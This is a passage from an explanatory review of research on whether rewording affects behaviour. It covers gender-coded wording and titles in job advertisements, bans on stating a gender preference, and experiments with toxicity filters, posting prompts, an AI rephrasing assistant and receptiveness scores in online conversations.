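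The researchers also used these requests to find out which other words employers associate with women. They trained a program to predict from the rest of the text whether an employer had asked for a man or a woman, then extracted the words that influenced its predictions. "Pleasant", "punctual" and "smile" strongly predicted a request for a woman, but advertisements with these words had a smaller share of women among their applicants. For words about personality in general, the more strongly the wording predicted a request for a woman, the fewer women tended to apply.

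This is a problem for any checker whose feminine word list comes from stereotypes. A tool built on Indian employers' habits would recommend adding "pleasant" to attract women, but there is no reason in the data to expect that to work. Comparing advertisements within occupations and states rules out some, but not all, of the other reasons women might avoid these jobs.

The results for words about the work itself were closer to what one would expect. Advertisements that mentioned night shifts, weekend work or frequent travel offered higher pay and attracted a smaller share of women. Advertisements that mentioned practical skills associated with women, such as bookkeeping or make-up, attracted more women and paid less.

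Removing an explicit request for a man or a woman can open the job to people the employer had ruled out. *What Happens When Employers Can No Longer Discriminate in Job Ads?*, a 2021 discussion paper, studies a Chinese job board that removed all such requests overnight. The groups of successful applicants then became more mixed. The board made the change unexpectedly and for all employers at once, so it can't be a sign that particular employers had become more open-minded. The paper is also among the few pieces of evidence on how employers respond to applicants, not just on who applies.

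Another common suggestion is to shorten the list of requirements, because women are thought to take such lists more literally than men and to apply only if they meet every item. Abraham, Hallermeier and Stein (2024), in *Words matter*, tested this with over 600 corporate jobs at Uber. They randomly assigned 60,000 viewers to see either the original advertisement or one without optional and superfluous qualifications. The trial's registration, *Job Credentials In the Labor Market*, lists about 30,000 people in each group.

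The edit raised applications by 7%, with similar increases among men and women, so it did not change the balance between the sexes. This is the best-designed of the studies for its own question, because both versions of each job were online at the same time and viewers were randomly shown one or the other. Its main limitation is that all the jobs were at one well-known company, about which viewers probably already had opinions.

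The Uber result also affects how to interpret the coded-word studies. Rewriting an advertisement to sound less masculine often means toning down its demands, as when "passion" becomes "interest". If milder demands attract more men as well as more women, an employer who counts only the women could see more of them applying after a rewrite and wrongly attribute the increase to the change in gender coding.

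### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between the studies comes from how much a reader can learn from the wording. A woman who reads a request for a male driver learns that she is unlikely to get the job. If she reads "Entwickler:in", she learns a little about the employer, perhaps that someone there has thought about women. She learns very little from "competitive", since half the advertisements she reads may contain it and she can't know whether the writer meant anything by it. The effects follow roughly the same order, from 10 or 15 points for explicit requests in India to between zero and four points for coded words.

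Readers' prior beliefs may also matter. Gorny and colleagues suggest that a gender-fair title can't overcome the expectation that an IT department is full of men, and that it adds little in marketing, where women already expect to be welcome, with business in between. In support, they found that IT jobs at companies outside the IT industry received about 1.9 more applications from women with a gender-fair title (p = 0.057), while jobs at IT companies did not. The explanation is reasonable, but they made this comparison after their planned analysis. The explanation also has to account for a large difference between business, where 44% of employees are women, and marketing, where 54% are. Beliefs may also depend on other advertisements nearby, as Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023) argue in *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments*.

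The position of the wording matters because a job title can influence everyone who scrolls past it, while a word in the fourth paragraph can influence only people who have opened the advertisement. Castilla and Rho's participants had already clicked on a link to learn more, and Uber's had already reached the job. In the Workwise experiment, women's clicks on business jobs rose by about 40%, close to the reported rise in applications. The title therefore seems to have led more women to open the advertisements, and those who did were about as likely to apply as before.

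Detecting a small effect takes a very large sample. Suppose 19% of an employer's applicants are women and a rewrite would raise this to 23%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change in a randomised test, the employer would need about 1,600 applicants for each version. The Canadian investment firm had 3,503 applicants in four years, so it would have needed nearly all of them. Detecting an increase of one percentage point would take about 25,000 applicants per version. Most employers will therefore never find out from their own data whether a rewrite worked, and seeing no difference after rewriting one advertisement is almost no evidence either way.

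Guessing gender from first names makes differences even harder to detect. Castilla and Rho did this, as did He and Kang for many applicants and StepStone for users who had not stated their gender. When a program counts some men as women and some women as men, the two groups tend to look more alike than they are, so some of the very small effects may be a little larger than they appear.

### From clicks to hires

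None of the experiments on coded words or job titles recorded who got the job. Applying takes much more effort than clicking, so more clicks don't guarantee more applications. In a laboratory study of 136 students by Gorny and colleagues, men looking at IT jobs clicked less often on gender-fair titles but were no less likely to shortlist those jobs. Someone who measured only clicks would have reported that the titles drive men away.

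The effect on hiring is just as uncertain. If a firm hired 25 people a year and women's share of hires matched their share of applicants, a four-point increase in that share would mean one more woman hired each year. The number would be lower if the additional women were less suited to the job or if the firm's recruiters favoured men. Workwise's automatic rating of how well applicants fit the job did not change with the title, which is some evidence that the additional women were no less suited to it.

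Wording may also influence recruiters. Hetjens and Hartmann describe a simulated hiring experiment by Horvath and Sczesny in which people read a job advertisement and then judged candidates. Participants rated women as a worse fit when the advertisement used only the masculine form of the job title. If that happens in real companies, changing the title could help women who would have applied anyway, which would not show up in a count of applications.

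| Study | Design and sample | Change or difference in wording | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castilla and Rho, platform data | Observational; 296,000 postings, about 487,000 job seekers | One standard deviation more feminine wording | 0.3% higher probability that a woman inquires, relative to a man | Employers chose the wording |
| Castilla and Rho, experiment | Randomised; about 1,500 people saw the job | Feminine, masculine or neutral version of one posting | No significant effect | Too small to detect modest effects; one part-time job |
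| He and Kang, company archive | Observational; 576 advertisements, 32,834 applicants | Existing differences in masculine wording | More masculine wording went with more male-typical names | Wording varies with the type of job |
| He and Kang, live advertisement | Before and after; one job, 3,503 applicants | Masculine words cut from 1.52% to 0.6% | Women's share up about four points | Not randomised; gender inferred from names |
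| He and Kang, laboratory | Randomised; 790 people | The same edit | More appealing to strongly identified women and weakly identified men | Ratings only; small subgroups |
| Gorny and colleagues | Randomised; 1,898 German advertisements | Gender-fair job title | About 50% more applications from women in business, none overall; no loss of men | Wide margin of error; positive result in one field of three |
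| Hetjens and Hartmann | Observational; 256,934 German listings, 47.9 million views | Different forms of job title | Larger share of views by women when the title has a feminine ending | Employers chose the titles; views only |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | Observational; 157,888 Indian advertisements, 6.45 million applications | Explicit requests and associated words | 15.5 points more women if requested, nearly 10 fewer if men requested | Other differences between jobs |
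| Abraham and colleagues | Randomised; 60,000 viewers, over 600 jobs | Optional and superfluous qualifications removed | 7% more applications, similar for men and women | One well-known company |

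## Does the effect last when every employer rewords?

The Canadian investment firm toned down its advertisement while other employers mostly didn't change theirs. If rewriting tools spread, job seekers will see the new wording everywhere, and the effect one employer saw could shrink or disappear. Whether it does depends on why wording affects applicants.

One explanation is that readers treat wording as a signal of something they can't see, such as a company's culture. How much they can reasonably infer from it depends on which other employers use the same words.

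### What a reader can infer

Gorny and colleagues describe this with a small model based on Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. Employers are either inclusive or traditional, and a job seeker begins with some belief *p* that a given employer is inclusive. A share *a* of inclusive employers use gender-fair wording, as does a share *b* of traditional ones, who may only want to look inclusive. A job seeker who sees the wording should then believe that the employer is inclusive with probability

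a × p ÷ (a × p + b × (1 − p))

Suppose that half of 100 employers are inclusive, and that 60% of the inclusive ones and 20% of the traditional ones use the wording. Then 30 of the 40 employers that use it are inclusive, so seeing the wording raises a reader's estimate of the chance that an employer is inclusive from 50% to 75%. Of the 60 employers that don't use it, 20 are inclusive, so not seeing it lowers the estimate to 33%.

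If a free rewriting tool raises the rates to 95% and 90%, an average of 47.5 inclusive employers and 45 traditional ones will use the wording. Seeing it then raises the belief that an employer is inclusive to only about 51%.

| Situation | Inclusive employers using the wording | Traditional employers using it | Belief after seeing it | Belief after not seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
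| Everyone gets the tool | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Only inclusive employers adopt it | 95% | 20% | 83% | 6% |

The last row shows that wording can become more common without becoming less informative. Readers learn from the ratio between the two rates, which is 3 to 1 before the tool and almost 1 to 1 once everyone has it. If only inclusive employers adopted the tool, the wording would become more common and also more informative.

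Employers would still have a reason to use the tool after it stopped making them look good. In this example, an advertisement with the old wording lowers a reader's belief to 33% both before and after rewording becomes common. An employer that refuses to reword therefore looks worse than average, while one that rewords looks average. A consultant who compared the two groups might still find a difference in applications and recommend the new wording to everyone, even though it could no longer make any employer look much better than average.

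Wording also cannot raise the average belief that an employer is inclusive, which is 50% across the 100 employers in every row of the table, as long as readers know how common the wording is in each group. Applications can still change, because people act on a belief only when it is high enough. If women apply only where they are at least 60% sure of an inclusive culture, they consider 40 of the 100 employers before the tool and none afterwards. If 40% is enough for them, they would send more applications but be worse informed. They consider the same 40 employers before the tool and more than 90 afterwards, but almost half of those are traditional, up from a quarter.

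The effect also depends on the reader's starting belief. With the original rates and a threshold of 60%, a reader who thinks only 10% of the employers in a field are inclusive raises her estimate to 25% when she sees the wording, which isn't enough to make her apply. A reader who starts at 90% would drop only to 82% if the wording were missing, so she applies either way. Gorny and colleagues use this to explain why they found an effect in business jobs but not in computing or marketing.

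### Neighbouring advertisements on a job board

Del Carpio and Fujiwara tested whether the effect depends on other employers, working with Get on Board, a Latin American technology job board. Spanish job titles, like German ones, are masculine by default, as in "ingeniero" (engineer). Between April and November 2020, the researchers randomly assigned all 2,535 advertisements submitted to either the board's normal editing or extra editing that replaced masculine forms. Staff rephrased sentences where they could and otherwise wrote both forms, as in "ingeniera/o". Employers could refuse the extra editing, but only two of 1,242 did.

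Overall, the editing had no detectable effect on women's share of applicants, which averaged 14.6% for the unedited advertisements. The estimate is a fall of 0.1 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval rules out a rise of more than about 1.3 points.

Del Carpio and Fujiwara then looked at what else job seekers would have seen. Most people on the board search for a job title and get a list of similar titles, newest first. The researchers therefore sorted the advertisements into 16 groups of similar titles, and counted two advertisements in the same group as neighbours if they were posted within three days of each other. For a designer job posted on 25 May, the neighbours were all other designer jobs posted from 22 to 28 May. If there were seven of these and staff had neutralised three, the share of edited neighbours was 43%. Because the editing was random, this share also varied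 at random. The analysis covers the 2,201 advertisements that fitted into a group and had at least one neighbour.

| Share of neighbours edited | Average share | Change in women's share of applicants (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of advertisements | about 20% | +3.7 | 1.5 |
| Middle half | about 50% | −1.6 | 0.9 |
| Highest quarter | about 80% | −0.9 | 1.3 |

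Women's share rose by a quarter of its usual level where few neighbours had the new wording, but there was no detectable effect elsewhere. An employer who ran a small trial where the wording was rare would therefore have reported a success, even though a government rule requiring it everywhere might have had no effect.

The gain in the first setting doesn't seem to have come at the expense of neighbouring advertisements, since unedited advertisements did not lose women when more of those around them were neutral. Among advertisements with few edited neighbours, women's share of hires also rose by 13 percentage points from a base of 20%. But that estimate is very imprecise, and only 508 advertisements in the whole experiment had hiring data, all from firms that chose to record it.

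The finding about neighbouring advertisements is less secure than the random assignment makes it look. The first version of the study, *Do Gender-Neutral Job Ads Promote Diversity?* (Del Carpio and Fujiwara, 2023), explained the average effect of zero differently. Its abstract and introduction report that neutral wording helped with in-person jobs in fields such as design, where women were already well represented, and they don't mention neighbouring advertisements. The 2026 version finds no clear difference between in-person and remote jobs. The researchers probably decided to examine neighbouring advertisements after seeing the data, so the effect could be luck, as could the result for business jobs on Workwise.

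Two checks support the result. The pattern disappeared when the researchers treated advertisements posted about a month later as if they were the neighbours. A machine-learning method that searches for whatever best predicts where the editing worked also ranked the share of edited neighbours first. This ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because methods of this kind tend to favour variables that can take more than two values. In one version of the check, the only two such variables were the share of edited neighbours and the number of neighbours, and they ranked highest.

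It is also unclear how unusual the neutral wording was, even in the first setting. About 44% of the unedited advertisements already had no gendered words in their title, job description or requirements. So roughly half of the neighbouring advertisements were neutral in this sense where staff had edited few of them, and roughly three-quarters where staff had edited most. That difference is fairly small to explain why a clear effect disappeared. However, many of the unedited advertisements counted as neutral only because their titles were in English, and a reader is more likely to notice "ingeniera/o" than an English title.

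### Whether the inference is correct

In a second experiment, Del Carpio and Fujiwara asked 546 graduates of Laboratoria, a non-profit that teaches women to code and design websites, what they inferred from the wording of job advertisements. Each woman rated two invented advertisements, one neutral and one masculine, in random order. On a scale from 0 to 10, neutral wording raised how likely they said they were to apply by about half a point, from 5.2, and their belief that the company had an inclusive culture by about 1.3 points. They also expected more women to work there. The wording did not change their view of whether they met the requirements, which suggests that it changed their opinion of the employer rather than of themselves.

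Most of this came from the second advertisement. Neutral wording in the first had no significant effect on the likelihood of applying, but neutral wording in the second raised that likelihood by about 1.3 points, because by then participants had a masculine version to compare it with. This fits the idea that wording matters when it stands out.

The researchers argue that participants weren't simply trying to please them, partly because a sentence about the company's commitment to diversity had little effect on most answers. The effect was larger on the second advertisement, but participants who had just read the other version could more easily guess what the study was about, so the larger effect is not strong evidence that they weren't trying to please the researchers.

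The women's inference is useful to them only if employers who use the wording really are different. On Get on Board, the edited wording was not evidence about the employer, because it was chosen at random. A woman who applied because "ingeniera/o" suggested flexible hours was wrong to treat the wording as evidence, even if the hours turned out to be flexible.

The inference may be partly right outside experiments. In their survey of people with hiring experience, Gorny and colleagues also had each person design a job advertisement, including its title. Participants could earn a bonus if a job seeker in a later study applied to it, which gave them a reason to choose whatever they thought would attract applicants. About two-thirds chose the gender-fair title. Those whose stated support for gender equality was one standard deviation higher were about 15 percentage points more likely to choose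 it. A one-standard-deviation difference in how much they expected the title to attract women made a difference of only about three points. Gorny and colleagues conclude that the title is a credible sign of the values of whoever chose it.

The model gives a rough estimate of how much a reader could learn from this. If the inclusive employer is one standard deviation above average in support for equality and the traditional employer is one below, the inclusive employer would use the title about 81% of the time and the traditional one about 52%. A reader who starts out thinking an employer is 50% likely to be inclusive should then move to about 61% after seeing the title, well below the 75% in the worked example.

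Even that may be an overstatement, because participants reported their values shortly after choosing the title, and some may have answered to seem consistent. A recruiter who supports equality can also work for a company where few women stay. The link exists only while people choose the title themselves, because if software inserts the colon by default, the recruiter's values don't influence it.

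Automatic writing could weaken signals from applicants in the same way. A cover letter that discussed the particular job used to suggest that the applicant had spent an evening on it. Now a language model can tailor a letter in seconds, so keen and indifferent applicants can send much the same one. An employer should therefore learn little about an applicant's interest from the letter. Both sides would do better to rely on signals that are hard to fake. For example, an applicant can do a short piece of work, and an employer can publish the share of women in each department.

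### Bans on asking for a man or a woman

Some changes in wording have affected a whole market. *What Happens When Employers Can No Longer Discriminate in Job Ads?* studies a Chinese job board that deleted its field for requesting men or women in March 2019. It compares the same advertisements before and after the change. Women's share of applications to jobs that had asked for men rose from 5.6% to 10.5%, and men's share of applications to jobs that had asked for women rose from 10% to 26%. The effect appeared in the first week and lasted for the six months of the study.

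After the ban, employers called women back more often than one might expect. Before it, women who ignored a request for men got callbacks 87% as often as the men who applied. Afterwards, with many more women applying, the figure was still 73%. In the published version of *What Happens When Employers Can No Longer Discriminate in Job Ads?*, women's share of callbacks for the former men's jobs rose by 61%, from a base of under 5%. The paper suggests that many of the requests had reflected weak preferences or outdated stereotypes. The ban had less effect on the most segregated occupations, such as drivers, electricians and nurses, where newcomers often need a qualification first.

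Card, Colella and Lalive (2023), in *Gender Preferences in Job Vacancies and Workplace Gender Diversity*, studied a 2005 campaign in Austria that reminded employers and newspapers that asking for a man or a woman in a job advertisement was illegal. Fines introduced a year earlier had made no visible difference. When the campaign began, more than 40% of vacancies on the country's largest job board stated a gender preference, and within a year fewer than 5% did.

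After the campaign, vacancies no longer showed which employers would have asked for a man or a woman, so Card and colleagues predicted this from the same firm's earlier requests when hiring for the same occupation. Relative to vacancies with no predicted preference, women's share of hires rose by 2.3 percentage points where the predicted preference was for a man, and men's share rose by 3.7 points where it was for a woman. Because the predictions were often wrong, the effect on vacancies that would have stated a preference was about twice as large. Firms that had made such requests did not grow more slowly, pay less or close more often.

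The Austrian figures cover only jobs filled by clients of the public employment service, whose staff suggest candidates to employers. The campaign may also have made some employers more careful about discrimination in general, so the missing words may not explain the whole effect.

Del Carpio and Fujiwara reconcile these results with their own by pointing out that requests for men were fairly rare, at 12.5% of advertisements in China and 20% in Austria, and therefore distinctive. But whether the signal encourages or discourages applicants seems to matter more. Before the campaign, women filled only 3% of the Austrian vacancies that asked for a man, so a woman who read such a request had good reason not to apply. Once the requests were gone, she could only go by what she knew about that kind of job, which was more encouraging. Removing a discouraging signal everywhere takes away information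 that kept people out, but an encouraging signal no longer carries the information that drew people in once every employer adds it.

A ban also affects employers directly. Some met and hired candidates whom their own request would have turned away. Replacing "ingeniero" with "ingeniera/o" leaves less room for this effect, because an employer that writes "ingeniero" usually considers women anyway.

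Employers who still want a man after a ban on stating a gender preference can use code words instead. The Chinese study lists this among the reasons a ban might fail, and its estimated effects are somewhat larger when advertisements that still stated a preference in their text are excluded. If employers began to use masculine-coded words instead of asking for a man, those words could become more informative after a ban. A rewriting tool that removed them from every advertisement would then make it harder for women to tell which employers to avoid.

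### Effects that don't depend on rarity

Wording might also affect readers directly, without their guessing anything about the employer. Del Carpio and Fujiwara cite experiments in which English speakers who read a generic "he" mostly imagined men, and others in which women remembered instructions better when the instructions mentioned women. If "ingeniero" makes a woman picture a man, changing the word could help no matter how many other employers had also changed it.

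The best evidence for this comes from outside hiring. When Israel introduced gender-neutral language in its college entrance exam, women did better on the quantitative questions, according to a 2023 study that Del Carpio and Fujiwara describe. Men's results did not change, and neither did women's on the verbal questions. Signalling is a less natural explanation here because the exam has no competitors and there is no employer whose culture a candidate might infer.

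A direct effect of rewording should have appeared on the job board whatever the neighbouring advertisements looked like, so the average effect of zero is evidence against a large one. The data can't exclude a small one, such as a rise of one percentage point from a base of 14.6%, which would still be worth having for an edit that takes almost no work.

Gorny and colleagues tried to separate the explanations in a laboratory study that tracked students' eyes as they chose among job titles. Women clicked somewhat more often on gender-fair titles for business jobs, though the effect was only marginally significant, and they did not spend a significantly larger share of their glances on those titles. For marketing jobs, participants looked at the gender-fair titles more but did not click on them more. The researchers take this as a sign that the titles change beliefs and don't merely attract attention.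 Their interpretation is partly reasonable, since the results are evidence against novelty as the cause. But eye-tracking hardly bears on whether wording changes what people imagine, because a reader can picture a man on seeing "Entwickler" without looking at the word any longer.

The two explanations are even harder to separate for coded words like "competitive". Participants in the 2011 experiments never mentioned the wording. They may have formed an impression of the employer without realising it, or the words may have affected them in some other way. No experiment has varied how many neighbouring advertisements contain coded words, so the job board's results are only a rough guide to what would happen if every employer used a gender decoder.

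The largest benefits might take years to appear. A girl who grows up reading advertisements for an "ingeniera/o" may be more likely to study engineering, and Del Carpio and Fujiwara acknowledge that a seven-month experiment with people already in the field can't detect this. The Chinese study suggests that more women might train as electricians once employers stop asking for men. These effects wouldn't depend on the wording being rare, and they could be strongest when every employer uses it.

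Austria comes closest to a test, because the law there also required neutral titles, and after 2006 newspaper advertisements almost always gave both the masculine and the feminine form. Card and colleagues followed firms until 2010 and found that those that used to ask for men employed a larger share of women than they otherwise would have. But the titles and the requests for men or women changed during the same campaign, so nobody can separate their effects. On Get on Board, firms whose advertisements had received the extra editing were no more likely to use neutral wording in their next ones.

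## Does milder language change how people treat each other?

Milder wording could do more in an online conversation than in a job advertisement, provided that people tend to return the tone they receive. A reader responds to an advertisement at most once, while each reply in an online argument affects the next. Researchers have tried three ways of making online language milder: hiding harsh posts from readers, asking writers to reconsider before they post, and offering writers different words. Only the third is rewriting in the strict sense, but the other two help to show whether people change because they read milder words or because they have to write them.

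These conversation experiments often use a tone score as their outcome, and sometimes the same program both picks the messages to change and measures how much they improved. The hiring studies mostly avoided this weakness by counting applicants, which doesn't depend on a word list.

### Hiding harsh posts from readers

For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues built a browser extension that could remove posts and comments from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube before users saw them. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements that did not mention toxicity. For two weeks the extension only recorded what people saw and did. It then began hiding every text that scored above 0.3 on the toxicity classifier Detoxify from 391 randomly chosen users, without notifying them. It usually acted within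 half a second and closed the gap in the feed. Over six weeks it removed about 7% of what the platforms served these users, which lowered the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%.

The users' own posts and comments also became less toxic. Their average score fell by 0.011 on Facebook (30% of the usual level) and 0.019 on Twitter (25%). The percentages are large because the usual level is low. On Twitter the average score was about 0.075, so the drop means roughly two fewer readers in a hundred would call an average post toxic. There was no clear change on YouTube, where people mainly watch videos.

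Detoxify both decided which posts to hide and measured this outcome. This is less of a problem because users did not know about the scores and had no reason to lower their own, but an error in the classifier would affect both the filtering and the measurement. Its makers warn that it reacts too strongly to swearing, so some users may have sworn less after seeing less swearing, without becoming any kinder. They may also have had less to be angry about, because the extension hid insults they might otherwise have answered. In a final survey, which only about half of the participants answered, users with and without the filter gave similar ratings to seven toxic posts. Six weeks of a milder feed had apparently not changed what they considered toxic.

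Users with the filter spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (9%) and 0.6 fewer on YouTube (7%), with no clear change on Twitter. Unlike toxicity scores, these figures don't depend on the classifier. Users also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other social sites, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. Taken at face value, about four-fifths of the time they stopped spending on the filtered platforms went to unfiltered ones.

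A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people suggests why. Those who saw more toxic posts were six percentage points more likely to open the comments underneath, even though they earned nothing by doing so. But participants found a hateful post less entertaining than a similar neutral one, and there were signs that they wanted more money to read such posts again. They found a post with swearing more entertaining than its cleaner version. A toxicity score puts both kinds of post on one scale, so much of what a program removes to lower the score may be words that readers don't mind.

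The follow-up, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), found that users reported more symptoms of anxiety and depression after six weeks with a filter that hid posts rated toxic. The filter covered Facebook, X and Reddit and hid posts that scored above 0.33 on Perspective, despite that tool's known flaws. The researchers ran the experiment once during the 2024 American election campaign and again in 2025, and analysed 664 people. Symptoms increased by 0.15 standard deviations, which was 0.7 points out of 21 for anxiety and 1.0 out of 27 for depression on the clinical questionnaires. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

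Missing posts alone are unlikely to be the cause, because the extension hid a similar amount of content at random for one control group, and these users' symptoms did not change. The researchers think the filter cut people off from their social surroundings, since a friend's hostile post also shows what the friend is arguing about. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, which supports this explanation. The effect on symptoms was also larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics.

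The questionnaires are independent of the toxicity score, which makes this stronger evidence than the change in people's posts. However, the analysis includes fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled, although the researchers found no sign that the filter influenced who dropped out. They added the loneliness questions only after the first group had finished its main survey, so the loneliness estimate relies on fewer people. The study also measured only the people who had the filter, so its results would not include anyone who received fewer insults because a filtered user had calmed down.

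The reason for the effect matters more for rewriting than its size. If people feel lonelier because their friends' posts have disappeared, a program that softened those posts and left them in the feed might avoid the harm, though neither experiment tested this. Such a program would also give users a false picture of how their friends talk.

### Asking authors to reconsider

Twitter, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok have introduced prompts that ask people to reconsider potentially offensive posts before publishing them, but leave the decision to the author. For six weeks in early 2021, Twitter scored replies in English before they appeared. If a reply exceeded a threshold for offensive language, a random half of users saw a message asking whether they wanted to review it, with buttons to send, edit or delete. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports on 219,052 users.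 All three researchers worked at Twitter at the time.

Those who could receive prompts sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, compared with 6.20 in the control group, a drop of 6.4%. They did not send significantly fewer replies overall, so the prompt doesn't seem to have silenced people. Most of the time they ignored it. They sent 69% of the flagged replies unchanged, deleted 9% and edited 22%. The researchers compared the original and final text of 100 edited replies:

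| What the author did | Share of edited replies |
|---|---|
| Removed a swear word or insult | 37% |
| Changed nothing of substance | 23% |
| Disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks | 18% |
| Abbreviated a swear word | 9% |
| Replaced one attack with another | 9% |
| Added an attack | 3% |

More than a quarter of the edits only disguised or shortened the swearing, which any reader would still understand but a classifier might miss. Twitter used the same classifier to trigger the prompt and to count offensive replies afterwards, so each disguised word it missed would have counted as a success.

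A rough calculation suggests that disguises were not the main reason for the drop, because unwritten, deleted and softened replies are enough to account for all of it. Users in the prompt group wrote about 1.94 flagged replies each, 0.12 fewer than the control group. They deleted 9% of those, or about 0.17 per user. Independent annotators, who saw only the final text, judged 34% of the edited replies to be inoffensive, or about 0.15 per user. These three reductions total 0.44 replies per user, slightly more than the 0.40 that the experiment found. The sum is imprecise, since someone who deletes one reply may write another, and some users may have learned to type the asterisks from the start.

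The classifier's flags were also fairly accurate. Before the experiment, annotators read 1,929 flagged replies together with the tweets they answered, and a majority judged 95% of the replies toxic. This check doesn't measure how many offensive replies the classifier missed.

Katsaros and colleagues also measured how other people replied to the flagged tweets. Of these replies, 2.9% were offensive in the prompt group and 3.1% in the control group, a difference of two in every thousand. This is the most direct evidence from Twitter on how people treat each other, because the people replying had seen no prompt. However, the two sets of tweets were not quite comparable. Users in the prompt group had already deleted some of theirs, and if those were the harshest, the remaining tweets would have drawn milder replies even if nobody had reworded anything.

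### Offering authors different words

A prompt warns writers that a message may have a problem but doesn't suggest an alternative. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) used a language model to suggest alternatives. In October 2022 they recruited 1,574 people to chat online about American gun laws, each with a partner who disagreed. In some pairs, one person had an assistant running on GPT-3. On every other turn, it offered three new versions of the message that person was about to send: one that restated the partner's point, one that acknowledged the partner's view as legitimate, and one that was more polite. The person could send any of these, edit them or keep the original.

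People who received suggestions accepted about two-thirds of them. In chats that lasted long enough for at least one suggestion, their partners rated the conversation about four percentage points higher on questions such as whether they had felt heard and understood. The partners' willingness to respect people who disagreed with them about guns was also 2.5 points higher, and about 6 points higher in chats that reached all four planned suggestions.

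Participants who had the assistant did not find their conversations significantly better, probably because their partners had no help being more considerate. Yet they too became more willing to respect opponents. Neither side's views on gun laws changed more than in the ordinary chats. The researchers had hoped for this, since they wanted to improve the conversation without steering anyone's opinion.

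Argyle and colleagues measured the outcomes by asking people questions rather than by scoring text with a program, so their study is better evidence about human reactions than the drop in offensive replies on Twitter. They used a program only to confirm that the suggestions had changed the tone, by counting hedges, expressions of agreement and similar features. However, people answered the questions a few minutes after a short chat, and someone who expresses respect for opponents in a survey may not treat the next opponent they meet any better.

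The larger effect in longer chats is less certain than the basic result. Only 44% of participants were in chats that reached the intended length. The researchers compared them with people in equally long chats without the assistant. This comparison is fair only if the assistant did not influence who stayed, and the researchers' checks support that assumption.

The study also can't show that milder words were what helped. Three in ten of the accepted suggestions restated the partner's argument, which gives the partner evidence that the writer read it. Another three in ten acknowledged the partner's view, and the remaining four in ten were plain politeness. A word list that rewards "please" and penalises "stupid" would capture the last group and miss much of the rest.

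### A tone score tested on the other side

Yeomans and several colleagues built a score that tries to capture the rest. They call the quality it measures conversational receptiveness, meaning language that shows a willingness to engage thoughtfully with an opposing view. A program counts certain kinds of phrase and adds them up with different weights, so the method resembles a word list. But the weights come from how receptive a text seemed to people who disagreed with its author. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* gives the weights for an updated version:

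| Kind of phrase | Weight |
|---|---|
| Agreement and acknowledgement ("I agree", "I understand") | about +0.26 each |
| Hedges and marks of opinion ("maybe", "I think") | about +0.04 each |
| Positive emotion ("great") | +0.03 |
| Reasoning ("because") | −0.004 |
| Negative emotion ("terrible") | −0.006 |
| Open disagreement ("I don't agree") | −0.02 |
| Limiting words ("just", "only") | −0.05 |
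| Negations ("never", "would not") | −0.07 |

Harsh words such as "terrible" barely affect the score, and giving reasons does not raise it. The weight on a phrase like "I understand" is almost four times the size of the weight on a negation. A writer could therefore raise the score by starting each message with "I understand" and "you are right that", even without understanding the other person.

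In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) tested whether the original score predicted other people's reactions. Government executives debated subjects such as the death penalty in online chats with someone who disagreed. Their partners preferred those with higher scores as teammates and advisers. The executives' own opinion of how receptive they had been did not predict this preference, which is a fair argument for having a score. On Wikipedia, editors who wrote more receptive posts were less likely to be personally attacked later in the discussion.

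In these two comparisons the writers chose their own words, so being pleasant or well informed might explain both their scores and the goodwill they received. Yeomans and colleagues therefore gave some writers a "recipe" of receptive phrases. Readers found these writers more desirable as future partners and their messages more persuasive. Given the gun-law chats, the persuasion result needs some caution, because readers can call a message persuasive without changing their opinion.

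The later experiments tested whether people respond to receptive language with receptive language of their own. In the main experiment, 729 people replied to a political opponent's short essay. A random half had first learned four receptive techniques and could win $50 for being among the most receptive writers, while the others had read about a new species of fish. Then 2,328 people who shared the essay writer's politics each read one of these replies and answered it.

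Training raised the writers' receptiveness by 0.53 standard deviations. Untrained people who replied to these writers scored 0.07 standard deviations higher on receptiveness than those who replied to untrained writers. They also rated both the writer and the writer's political side more highly on traits such as trustworthiness and reasonableness.

This is close to an ideal test of optimisation because the writers were trying to raise a score and readers gave their opinions without using that score. The readers' opinions improved, so the phrases had some effect even when writers used them for money. The evidence for an effect on replies is weaker because the same program measured both the messages and the replies. However, the researchers found that mimicry could explain only part of the rise in receptiveness in replies. Recipients who repeated the same kinds of phrase accounted for 45% of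 the rise, and those who used different receptive phrases accounted for 38%.

Live feedback on the score can teach people to raise it further. In an experiment with 1,104 people, Yeomans (2022) compared a written recipe with an automatic coach that showed writers which features they were using. Both methods raised receptiveness, but the recipe's effect faded over time while the coach's grew. Because the outcome was the receptiveness score itself, the growth could mean that writers became more considerate or that they got better at raising the score.

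### Labels for patients

The wording of a medical note can affect the patient, because a doctor who reads a colleague's note forms an impression of the patient before they meet. Kelly and Westerhoff (2010), in *Does it matter how we refer to individuals with substance-related conditions?*, gave 516 clinicians at two mental health conferences a short description of a man in court-ordered treatment. The description called him either "a substance abuser" or someone with "a substance use disorder", chosen at random. Clinicians who read "abuser" agreed more that he was to blame and that punishment was appropriate. The two groups did not differ on two other scales, which covered how much of a threat he posed and whether he needed treatment. A difference on one scale of three is modest support, though the participants were trained professionals and the two texts differed only in the label.

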